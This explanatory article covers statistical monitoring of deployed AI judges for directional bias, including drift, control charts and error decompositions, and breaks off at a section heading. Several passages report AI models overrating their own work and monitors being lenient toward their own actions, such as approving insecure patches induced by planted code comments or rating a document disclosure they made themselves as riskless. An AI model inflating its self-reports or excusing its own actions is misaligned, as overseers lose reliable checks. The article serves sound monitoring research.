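# Monitoring deployed AI models for systematic directional bias in their judgments

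## What is directional bias in a model's judgments, and why does it need its own monitoring?

A model's judgments have directional bias when they are too high or too low on average. For example, a model that rates insurance claims for risk will rate some claims too high and others too low. Its ratings have directional bias if they are half a point too low on average, but not if the errors cancel out, however large the individual errors are. Bias in this sense does not imply prejudice against a group of people, although a model can have that fault as well.

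Directional bias now matters in practice because language models make such judgments in bulk. They screen content, grade the output of other models and return verdicts in safety checks, as Huang (2026) notes in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Their errors can fall mostly in one direction. In *QuantiBias* (2026), an AI judge was given the same answers again a day later, and it moved 24 of 75 out of one category and none into it.

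### Judgments, audits and signed errors

A *judgment* is a number or category that a model assigns to an item: a risk rating of 4 out of 10, a grade of B for another system's essay, or an estimate of 90% that its own repair of a program works. The *reference value* is what the operator checks the judgment against, such as a later outcome (the repaired program crashed), a test result or a careful human rating. An *audit* obtains the reference value for one judgment, so having people re-rate twenty items counts as twenty audits. Audits take time and money, so operators usually audit only a small share of judgments. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production system in which human raters review a sample of about 300 items a week.

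The *signed error* is the model's judgment minus the reference value. If the model rates an item's risk as 4 and the reviewer rates it 6, the signed error is −2, which means the model has understated the risk. Lenient judgments always produce negative signed errors on a risk scale, but they produce positive ones when the high end of the scale is favourable, such as when a model grades essays too generously or reports success at a task it failed.

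*Directional bias* is a mean signed error that differs from zero, or from a baseline the operator has decided to accept. *Noise* is the scatter of the signed errors around their mean, measured by their standard deviation. For example, signed errors of −3, +1, −2 and 0 have a mean of −1, and each lies one or two points from that mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the same distinction in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, where he called bias the average of error and noise its variability. Kahneman mainly meant the scatter between people who do the same job, such as underwriters pricing the same policy, whereas a single model's errors scatter across items.

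*Drift* is a change in directional bias over time. It may be sudden, as when a software update lowers every rating a little overnight, or gradual, as when the mean falls by a hundredth of a point a day. Drift is harder to detect when it is small relative to the noise. The *standardized shift* measures this relative size as the change in directional bias divided by the standard deviation of the signed errors.

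In a hypothetical deployment, an operator's model rates 1,000 items a day for risk on a scale from 0 to 10. Each day the operator picks 20 items at random, and a person who cannot see the model's ratings rates them again. Random selection lets the 20 items represent the rest. Hiding the model's ratings keeps them from influencing the reviewer, which would shrink the differences the audit is meant to measure. The signed errors have a standard deviation of 2.0, including any scatter the reviewer adds. Their mean is 0 at first, then moves to −0.5 on an unknown date and stays there. Ignoring the sign, the standardized shift is 0.5 divided by 2.0, or 0.25.

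### Why the direction of error matters

Suppose a model's ratings have a bias of half a point and independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. In any one rating, the bias is trivial compared with the random error. When *n* ratings are added up, the random errors largely cancel because they fall on both sides of the truth, and their total has a standard deviation of 2.0 × √*n*. The bias always falls on the same side, so it contributes 0.5 × *n* to the total, which grows faster as ratings are added.

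| Ratings | Typical total error from noise | Total error from the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,000 (one day) | 63 | 500 |
| 10,000 (ten days) | 200 | 5,000 |
| 365,000 (one year) | 1,208 | 182,500 |

The total effects of bias and noise are about equal in size after sixteen ratings. After ten days, bias has lowered the operator's total recorded risk by 5,000 points, while noise has shifted it by about 200 points in either direction.

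The noise column assumes that errors are independent. If a model makes the same mistake on many similar items, the mistakes cancel less well. A correlation of only 0.01 between every pair of errors would raise the ten-day figure from 200 to about 2,000. Correlated errors are a real possibility. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that a deployed model's outputs form a dependent stream, in which users adapt to earlier answers and feedback shapes later ones. Even then, the bias is larger than the noise, and it keeps growing faster once the correlated items have passed.

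Totals matter to operators who use the ratings to set a budget or a reserve. Other operators act on each rating separately, and bias affects them by moving items across a cut-off. Suppose every item rated 7 or more goes to a specialist. If the errors follow a bell curve, an item whose reference value is exactly 7 reaches the specialist half the time before the change and about 40% of the time after it. The curve is an approximation because a scale that stops at 0 and 10 cuts off the largest errors. Noise alone also misdirects some items, but it moves harmless items above the cut-off as well as risky items below it. The downward bias causes more missed risks and fewer needless referrals, so the specialists have less work and no reason to complain.

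### Why no single rating gives it away

After the change, about 40% of the model's ratings are still too high. A rating two points too low is only about 1.24 times as probable under the biased model as under the unbiased one, and a rating four points too low is 1.6 times as probable. A reviewer who studied either rating would find an ordinary mistake of a kind the model has always made.

An operator cannot recognize a half-point bias in a model's risk ratings from a single rating, only from the statistics of many. Kahneman ascribes this property to noise, but thinks that one can recognize bias in a single decision, such as when an employer turns down a woman because she is a woman. This is true when the cause is visible, which it is not in a slightly shifted rating.

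An operator might still try to catch the bias one audit at a time, with an alarm whenever a signed error exceeds three standard deviations (here, six points) in either direction. Classic factory control charts use this rule. A *false alarm* is an alarm that sounds when nothing has changed. The *average run length* (ARL) is the mean number of audits until an alarm, so when nothing has changed it is the mean number between false alarms. For a rule that checks each audit separately, that false-alarm ARL is one divided by the chance of a false alarm at each audit. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives 370 for the three-standard-deviation rule, which at twenty audits a day means one false alarm every eighteen or nineteen days.

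Once the mean has moved to −0.5, the same bell-curve calculation gives an average run length (ARL) of 281, or fourteen days. The alarm therefore goes off nearly as often for the unbiased model as for the biased one, so it gives the operator almost no information about whether a model is biased.

The *detection delay* is the number of audits between a real change and the alarm. If the model changes just after audit 1,000 and the alarm comes at audit 1,200, the delay is 200 audits. Those audits take ten days, during which the model rates 10,000 items and the bias shifts their ratings by a total of 5,000 points.

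General measures of accuracy reveal directional bias little better than single ratings do. In the example, the root-mean-square error, a common summary of how far off the ratings are regardless of sign, rises only from 2.00 to about 2.06. An operator who watches only that number would attribute the rise to chance. Averaging the errors with their signs kept makes the change visible.

### Why one test is not enough

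A test before release can measure directional bias precisely. With 10,000 audits, the operator would know the mean signed error to within a few hundredths of a point. But the result applies only to the model and items tested, at the time of the test.

Providers change the models they serve, sometimes without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the same one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which providers offer their models. They tracked the probabilities attached to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of each reply, and from shifts in these they identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Nineteen OpenAI endpoints showed no change, and 34 of the 37 changes affected models whose weights are public. A shift in these probabilities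 also doesn't necessarily move a model's ratings up or down, so the figure is a rough guide to how often an earlier test result may have gone out of date.

A model's measured errors can change because the items it judges change, even if the model stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) calls it "judge drift" when a fixed model agrees less with the human standard as the cases it evaluates change. For example, if a model has always underrated one kind of claim, its mean signed error will become more negative when more claims of that kind arrive, even though it would have given each one the same rating a year earlier.

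Testing can also miss a bias that is already present at release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The problem appeared in conversation rather than in ratings, but a bias in ratings can be missed for the same reason, because a model can do well on a set of tests when none of them measures the direction in which it has shifted.

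User complaints are a poor substitute for monitoring directional bias, because someone who receives a risk rating of 5 where 5.5 would have been right sees no error to report. Even when users can see that answers are bad, their complaints can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how three product changes made the company's programming tool, Claude Code, worse in the spring of 2026. The first reports were hard to tell from the normal variation in feedback, and the company's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the same difficulty with three infrastructure bugs in the summer of 2025.

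A yearly check shortens the wait to six months on average, if the change is equally likely on any day of the year. By then, the model has made some 180,000 ratings since the change and understated risk by a total of 91,000 points. The check may also fail. For example, if the change happened three months before the end of the year and the operator samples evenly from the whole year's ratings, the mean signed error will be about −0.125, a quarter of the real bias.

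So the operator has to keep checking for bias, and repeated checking changes the statistics. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, drew on workshops with more than 250 participants. The questions they left open included how often to monitor and how statistical practice should change between development and continuous use.

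A single test has a fixed sample and ends in one decision. The tester accepts, say, a 5% chance of a false alarm and chooses a sample large enough to detect the bias that matters. Daily testing continues indefinitely as new data arrive, so the total sample isn't fixed. The mean of one day's twenty signed errors has a standard error of 0.45, so a bias of −0.5 is only slightly more than one standard error from zero, and a test at the 5% level would detect it on about one day in five. The same test would produce about eighteen false alarms in a year when nothing had changed.

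Testing each day separately also discards the evidence from earlier days. Ten days of audits pooled together have a standard error of 0.14, which is small enough to make a bias of −0.5 clear. But the operator doesn't know when the change happened, and so doesn't know which days to pool. A window that starts too early includes audits from before the change, which dilute the bias, while one that starts too late contains too few audits. A good method therefore has to search for the date of the change while the data are still arriving. Xie describes the task as choosing an alarm time, which is a rule for when to stop and declare a change. The rule should keep false alarms rare while the system is stable and detect a change soon after it happens. It is judged by two quantities instead of the chance of error in one test: the average run length (ARL) when nothing has changed, and the detection delay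 when something has.

### Where the tools come from

Forecasters and manufacturers dealt with directional bias long before language models were used as judges. A company whose sales forecasts run slightly high every month builds up unsold stock. To catch this, forecasters devised the *tracking signal*, which is a running sum or smoothed average of the signed errors, divided by the typical size of an error. Factories have a similar problem when a machine slowly goes out of adjustment while each part still passes inspection. Walter Shewhart drew the first control charts at Bell Labs in the 1920s, and in 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published the *CUSUM chart*, which accumulates small deviations until they cross a threshold. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a guide to statistical software, recommends it for detecting small shifts and gradual drift.

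Some writers on AI evaluation have begun to borrow from this tradition. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), for instance, recommends process-control methods for monitoring the scores that AI judges give after deployment. A factory gauge can measure the diameter of a bolt in a moment, but the operator of a model has no reference value until a person has read the claim and thought about it, and in the example this happens for twenty items in a thousand.

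## Do deployed models really err in one direction, and does that change?

Researchers have found directional bias in models' estimates of their own success, and systematic shifts in their ratings of risk and their decisions about people. The size of these effects differs between models, versions and dates. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks rather than live systems, because benchmarks make audits easy. For example, when a model writes a program, the program's tests provide the reference value immediately.

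### Models mostly overrate their own work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues gave three coding models 100 tasks picked at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to software projects. Another copy of the same model then read each patch (a proposed change to the code) and estimated the probability that it was correct, without seeing the test results. The signed error is the estimate minus the reference value, which is 1 for a patch that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails. An estimate of 73% therefore has an error of +0.73 if the patch fails and −0.27 if it passes. Over many patches, these errors cancel if the average estimate equals the share of patches that pass.

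All three models overestimated how often their patches would pass, so their errors did not cancel out. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of passing, but only 35% of its patches passed. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61% and 27%. With 100 tasks, the standard error of each gap is five or six percentage points, so chance cannot account for gaps this large.

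Hard tasks leave more room for overestimates than for underestimates, which could exaggerate the effect. But the asymmetry remains when failures and successes are analyzed separately. Across all the ways of asking, 62% of estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

The bias also depended on when and how the researchers asked. The mean signed errors below are in percentage points and all come from the same 100 tasks.

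| Model | Before starting | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | Finished patch | Finished patch, with instructions to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | +35 | +32 | +28 | +12 | +39 | +26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +77 | +65 | +58 | +45 | +55 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +37 | +31 | +10 | −10 | +34 | +20 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from overestimating its success by 37 points to underestimating it by 10, although neither the model nor the tasks had changed. Its estimates declined during the work, but they fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded, so the decline did not mean that the model was learning which attempts would fail. The mean signed error can therefore be near zero even when the estimates are almost useless for predicting which patches work.

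Other models also overestimate how often they will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. The overestimate shrank steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks in which a model operates a computer through typed commands. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points. Two much smaller models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points respectively.

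Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models for a new estimate after each step of a longer coding task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. In an experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, however, Claude Opus 4.5 became less overconfident. The two experiments used different models, tasks and prompts, so their results do not give a general rule for how the bias changes during a task.

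Whether a model errs in one direction, and whether that changes, may depend partly on what it has to judge. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models that process both images and text carry out simulated household tasks, such as putting a key on a table. The simulator recorded the true state of the room, and sometimes made an action fail or undid an earlier result. As a task went on, the models' forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate, but they increasingly overestimated their current progress. They often reported progress when nothing had changed, and they missed setbacks.

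If an operator averaged both kinds of judgment, these two trends would partly cancel out. The mean signed error can also rise even if the model hasn't changed, because the system has started to request progress reports later in each task.

Models often overrate their own work, but not always. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had coding agents rebuild programs from scratch and score their own work from 0 to 100, then compared these scores with the percentage of hidden tests the programs passed. In an early experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average. In a later one, GPT-5.6 Sol still overrated itself, giving scores in the mid-90s to several programs that passed fewer than half of their tests. Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

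The cause of the reversal from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is unclear because the researchers changed the question as well as the model. At first they told the agent to print a score before it stopped working. Later they asked "How well did you do?" in a separate message after it had finished. Opus 4.8 also passed about 65% of the tests on average, while Opus 5 passed about 97%. A model that gave itself 85 every time would overrate itself by 20 points in the early experiment and underrate itself by 12 in the later one, without judging its work any differently.

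The direction can even differ between two kinds of judgment by one model. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.6 Sol to forecast how long it would need for each of 222 tasks, and 83% of its forecasts were too high, with a typical overestimate of about threefold. Sol overestimated the quality of its work but underestimated its speed. An operator needs a separate mean signed error for each kind of judgment, since a general label such as "overconfident" would be wrong for some of them.

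### Models are more lenient towards their own actions

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model rates an action differently when the action appears to be its own. Ten models rated code patches and computer actions for correctness or risk, mostly on a scale from 0 to 10. In the baseline, the action came from the user in a fresh conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared as the model's own output, either in the same reply as the rating or in an earlier reply. The researchers could show a model the same patch in a fresh conversation and in an earlier reply, so the patch's quality cannot explain a difference between those ratings.

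Every model showed the effect in at least some tests. The models were lenient toward actions that appeared to be their own, scoring them higher for correctness and lower for risk.

In one test, researchers planted comments in a program's files urging the model to write insecure code, and kept the patches in which it complied. The monitoring model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch was presented as the monitor's own work. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just disclosed the document itself. Extreme shifts towards harsher ratings also occurred, but were five to ten times rarer.

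Khullar and colleagues' results for code correctness suggest that leniency does not raise every rating equally, so the operator could not correct it by subtracting a constant. They used the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counted as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

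The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier reply, and 0.89 when the patch and the rating were in the same reply. The share of pairs in the wrong order therefore rose from about 1 in 100 to 11 in 100. Adding a constant to every rating would leave the order unchanged, except where ratings reach the end of the scale. The extra leniency must then have gone mainly to the faulty patches, so the bias depends on the item. GPT-5's ratings of its own code also rose more for incorrect solutions than for correct ones.

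A fresh conversation removes one cause of leniency, but it does not ensure accurate judgments, and the near-perfect baseline does not carry over to every setting. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the reviewers also saw each finished patch in a new context, but their AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.58, and they still overestimated success by 34 to 55 points. Their tasks were different and harder.

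Explicitly telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect on its ratings. The leniency was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, and much weaker or absent when another model or a person had produced it. A developer who tests a monitoring model on a fixed set of other people's examples will therefore tend to underestimate its leniency towards its own actions. If the operator uses that result as the baseline, the baseline will be wrong from the start.

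### The size of a bias changes between versions and dates

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) ran the same test on commercially available models in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total. In each call, a model read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The baseline pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, so differences in the amounts show which founders the model favoured.

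No one knows the correct investment, so Facchini could not calculate signed errors. But if the cases are identical, the correct investments cannot have changed, so any change in the average amount is also a change in the average signed error.

By September 2026, only one of the four original models was still available under its old name, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, in which the date marks a particular version. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts as a year earlier. The model invested €16,950 more in graduates of elite universities than in others in 2025, and €12,966 more in 2026. Its preference for founders with French names over White Americans disappeared, and its mean investment fell by 4.7%.

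A joint test of nine differences between groups gave a p-value of 0.005, so changes this large would arise about once in 200 repetitions if nothing had changed. None of the nine was significant on its own in a stricter analysis that corrected for the number of tests and treated the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the independent units. There is therefore good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but only weak evidence about which preferences changed.

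Variation from run to run seems too small to explain the whole change. gpt-4.1's preference for elite universities was 0.47 standard deviations in 2025, 0.37 a year later, and 0.38 five weeks after that. Other models varied more. Claude Fable 5.1's preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same five weeks, a change that remained significant in the stricter analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had moved nearly as far between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini repeated each model's run only once, so the normal variation between runs remains uncertain.

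The direction of the preference was much more stable than its size. On the baseline pitch, models from five providers favoured elite graduates in all 16 runs.

Each new version of a model needs new measurements, even within the same model family. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three successive versions from each of four open-weight families (models whose weights anyone can download) on questions about truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one version to the next, compared with 2.2 points in a simulation with only sampling noise. Nearly half of the changes were for the worse. The scores are shares of correct answers, so they do not show whether the errors moved in one direction.

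### Slow drift in a frozen model remains unproven

These studies show that models have directional bias and that measured biases differ between versions and dates, but not that a frozen model drifts. If the weights, prompt, settings and software all stay the same, the model's replies to identical items vary only at random, which gives no reason to expect a trend.

Facchini could not determine whether OpenAI had changed how it ran gpt-4.1 or replaced the model behind the name. The 2025 records also lacked the version name that the provider returns with each reply. Two measurements a year apart cannot distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. To test properly for slow drift, a researcher would run fixed weights on their own computers and measure the same items repeatedly over many months.

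An operator needs the distinction mainly when looking for a cause. The signed errors can drift even when the model is unchanged, because they also depend on the instructions, the items and the reviewers.

### What makes the bias change

Providers update both their models and the systems that run them. Facchini reviewed providers' documents and found that OpenAI changes its infrastructure a few times a year, and that these changes can alter the output of the same model. Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In October 2026, Google began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but an operator who looked only at the model's replies would not have learned of it.

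Operators can change the bias by editing a prompt. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing models to look for bugs, the mean signed error fell by 13 to 15 points, with the same models and patches. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell almost equally for working and faulty patches, so the new wording moved the bias without helping the model tell them apart. Even with the same wording, moving a request for a risk rating from a new conversation to the end of the one in which the model did the work could introduce the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured.

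Bias can drift gradually as the mix of cases changes. If the insurance model rates flood claims two points too low and has no bias on other claims, a rise in flood claims from 5% to 30% of the total over a year moves the mean signed error from −0.1 to −0.6. Harder tasks can have a similar effect. On a harder benchmark, the models Suvarna and colleagues tested lowered their predictions by less than their success rates fell, so their overestimates grew by two or three points.

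When a developer trains one model to produce answers that another model grades highly, the grader's errors can also become more favourable over time. The training rewards good answers, but also answers that the grader overrates. If the grader gives too much credit for length, the trained model will tend to write longer answers, and the grader will overrate a growing share of them. The grader's mean signed error then rises even though the grader has not changed.

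Selection can turn unbiased noise into directional bias. Suppose a system writes ten equally good drafts and keeps the one with the highest grade. If the grader's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the chosen draft's grade will be about three points too high on average. An audit that sampled at random from all ten drafts would find no bias, so the operator has to audit the drafts the system keeps.

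## How much of the error is bias, and how much is noise?

The mean squared error of a model's judgments equals the square of its directional bias plus the variance of its signed errors, which is the noise. An operator who keeps the signs of the errors can therefore calculate how much each contributes. Adding a constant to every rating can remove a uniform bias but does not change the noise, so noise needs a different remedy.

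### Splitting the squared error

The *mean squared error* (MSE) is the average of the squared signed errors. To split it, write each signed error *e* as the mean signed error *b* plus a deviation *d* from that mean:

*e*² = *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*²

Now average over all the audited items. The middle term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero, and the average of *d*² is the variance *s*², the square of the standard deviation. That leaves

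MSE = *b*² + *s*²

The signed errors −3, +1, −2 and 0 have a mean squared error of 3.5. The bias is −1, so its square contributes 1.0, and the variance contributes the other 2.5. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) applied this decomposition to business forecasts in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. They subtracted the forecast from the outcome, which reverses the sign of each error but doesn't change its square.

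Suppose the insurance operator replaces its risk model with a later version. The last two rows assume that the errors follow a bell curve.

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | 0 | −0.8 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| MSE | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Share of MSE due to bias | 0% | 20% |
| Ratings at least two points too low | 16% | 23% |
| Ratings at least two points too high | 16% | 4% |

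An accuracy dashboard would show MSE falling by 20% and the average absolute error falling from 1.60 to 1.43 points. Yet the later version understates the day's total risk by 800 points and seriously underrates more claims than the first version did. Adding 0.8 to every rating would remove the bias and reduce the MSE to 2.56. As Mincer and Zarnowitz point out, this correction keeps working only if the forecasting method and the process behind the outcomes stay the same.

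The bias share can look small even when the bias matters, because it compares squares. A bias of half a point with a standard deviation of 2.0 makes up only 6% of the MSE, but in a total of more than sixteen ratings, the accumulated bias exceeds the standard deviation of the noise. The share is also unreliable in small samples. With twenty audits, an unbiased model will show a bias share of about 5% on average, by chance. An operator should therefore report the mean signed error and its standard error alongside the share.

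Some evaluations of AI judges already report both kinds of error. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) compared five AI judges with human experts. GPT-5.4's grades differed from the experts' by an average of 10.2 percentage points in either direction, but its average grade was only 1.1 points too low. The mean squared error (MSE) can't be smaller than the square of the average absolute error, so bias accounted for at most about 1% of GPT-5.4's MSE. The other four judges were too lenient by 2.0 to 6.6 points on average.

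### Theil's split

The variance of the signed errors has several possible causes. The Dutch economist Henri Theil separated two of them in *Economic Forecasts and Policy* (1958), which grew mostly out of his work at the Central Planning Bureau in The Hague, as Theil (1990) recalls in *Econometric Research in the Early 1950s*. Let *u* be the standard deviation of the model's ratings, *v* that of the reference values, and *r* the correlation between them. Then

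MSE = *b*² + (*u* − *v*)² + 2*uv*(1 − *r*)

The formula follows from the standard expression for the variance of a difference, *u*² + *v*² − 2*uvr*. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) gives a short proof.

The first term is the bias. The second is positive when the model's ratings spread over a narrower or wider range than the reference values. The third reflects imperfect correlation between the model's ratings and the reference values.

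Suppose the reference values have a standard deviation of 2.0. The first version's ratings also have a standard deviation of 2.0, and their correlation with the reference values is 0.5. The later version's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.6 with the reference values.

| Part of the MSE | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0 | 0.64 |
| Unequal spread | 0 | 0.64 |
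| Imperfect correlation | 4.00 | 1.92 |
| Total | 4.00 | 3.20 |

The operator can correct bias by adding a constant to the ratings or revising the instructions. The obvious remedy for unequal spread is to stretch or compress the ratings, or to show the model examples from the whole scale. Neither kind of adjustment changes the correlation, which improves only if the model gets better evidence, uses it better or rates more consistently.

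Stretching the ratings can increase the error, however. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* explains a 1973 objection by the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold that even the best possible forecast need not vary as much as the outcomes. A model with little information about a claim minimizes its expected squared error by rating the claim close to the average. Stretching the later version's ratings to a standard deviation of 2.0 would make the spreads match but raise the variance of the signed errors from 2.56 to 3.20.

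Granger and Newbold preferred a split based on regression, which Mincer and Zarnowitz also used. It starts with the straight line that best predicts the reference value from the model's rating. If the line has slope *k*, then

MSE = *b*² + (1 − *k*)²*u*² + (1 − *r*²)*v*²

The middle term is now zero when a one-point difference between ratings corresponds, on average, to a one-point difference between reference values. The later version has a slope of 1, so it meets this condition and the spread of its ratings needs no correction. The first version has a slope of 0.5 and a middle term of 1.0. Moving each of its ratings halfway towards their average would remove that term and cut the MSE from 4.0 to 3.0.

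Mincer and Zarnowitz found this fault in real forecasts. One set of forecasts of US gross national product (GNP) for 1953–63 had a mean error of less than $2 billion, when GNP averaged $458 billion. Bias made up less than 5% of the MSE, but the slope term made up 55%.

Ratings that minimize squared error can still be poorly suited to a fixed cut-off. Suppose the reference values average 5, 16% of them are 7 or more, and both they and the model's ratings follow a bell curve. Even after the operator adds 0.8 to the later version's ratings, only 5% of them reach 7. The operator would have to lower the cut-off to about 6.2 to send 16% of claims to a specialist.

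### The version for probabilities

For probability estimates, where every reference value is 1 or 0, the mean signed error is the average forecast minus the event rate, and the MSE is called the *Brier score*.

A model can match the event rate on average and still give poor probabilities. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a more detailed split in 1973, which Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) cite in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* as the classical analysis:

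Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate it, the operator groups items that received the same forecast. *Reliability* is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its event rate, weighted by group size. It measures calibration, and smaller is better. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's event rate and the overall rate. It measures discrimination, or how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and larger is better. *Uncertainty* is the overall event rate multiplied by one minus that rate, so it depends only on the items.

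For example, a coding model gives 50 patches a 90% chance of passing their tests and another 50 a 60% chance. In fact, 60% of the first group pass and 20% of the second. The average forecast is 75% and the pass rate is 40%, so the bias is +35 percentage points.

- Reliability is the average of 0.30² and 0.40², or 0.125.
- Resolution is the average of 0.20² and 0.20², or 0.04.
- Uncertainty is 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.24.

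The Brier score is therefore 0.125 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.325. The square of the bias is 0.1225, so nearly all of the 0.125 calibration error comes from overestimating both groups by similar amounts. Subtracting 35 points from every forecast would remove most of it.

Now suppose a model gives half its patches a 90% chance of passing and the other half a 10% chance, and that 70% of the first group and 30% of the second pass. The average forecast and the overall pass rate are both 50%, so the forecasts have no directional bias. But they are too extreme, and their Brier score of 0.25 is the same as the model would get by answering 50% every time.

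The uncertainty term can mislead an operator who watches only the total Brier score. If the pass rate falls from 40% to 10%, uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.09, and the score can improve even if calibration and discrimination are unchanged.

### Bias, information and noise

A model's judgments may be noisy because it lacks relevant information or because it responds to things unrelated to the outcome. The splits above don't separate these two sources. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) proposes a statistical model, BIN, that estimates them separately. In BIN, "noise" means only variation unrelated to the outcome, which is narrower than the scatter of signed errors.

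Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate the difference between information, noise and bias. A forecaster who sees neither toss should give two heads a probability of 25%. One who sees the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation reflects information. If the forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one, the forecasts vary just as much, but the variation is noise. A forecaster who sees neither toss and wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased, and says 36%.

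In the BIN model, each event has a hidden score that sums up everything relevant to it, and the event happens if the score is above zero. The forecaster has an imperfect reading of that score. Bias is the mean of the readings minus the mean of the scores. Information is the covariance between the readings and the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise is the variance of the readings minus that covariance.

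No one can observe the hidden scores, so the estimates depend on assumptions. Satopää and colleagues assume that the scores and readings are normally distributed, that forecasters in the same group are interchangeable, and that events are independent, with the same base rate and expected bias, information and noise. They also assume that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. Forecasters who did know would correct for them, and no one could then estimate the original bias and noise from the forecasts alone.

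In simulations, the estimates stayed reasonably accurate when the scores weren't normally distributed or the events were somewhat dependent. The assumption that bias stays constant is the most problematic for an operator, because drift violates it. Fitting the statistical model separately to different periods would help, but would leave fewer audits in each.

Satopää and colleagues applied BIN to a geopolitical forecasting tournament with thousands of human participants. They estimated that eliminating noise would roughly halve the Brier score, while eliminating bias would reduce it by about a quarter. Training meant to counter biases improved individuals' accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. An operator who edits a prompt to remove a bias should therefore check the mean signed error afterwards, because the overall score may have improved for another reason.

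Turtel and colleagues, who include two of the BIN model's creators, applied it to language models. They trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, using a different scoring rule as the reward for each. On 965 new questions, the copy trained on the Brier score scored 0.1648 and the copy trained on a logarithmic score scored 0.1653. These results were nearly equal, but the Brier-trained copy used more information and the other had less noise. The difference persisted when the researchers retrained both with three random seeds.

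Whether a model's error is mostly bias or mostly noise affects how an operator should use it. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of people's forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging several of a model's ratings of the same claim can likewise make its judgments more consistent, but it won't correct ratings that are half a point too low on average.

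### When the average hides a bias

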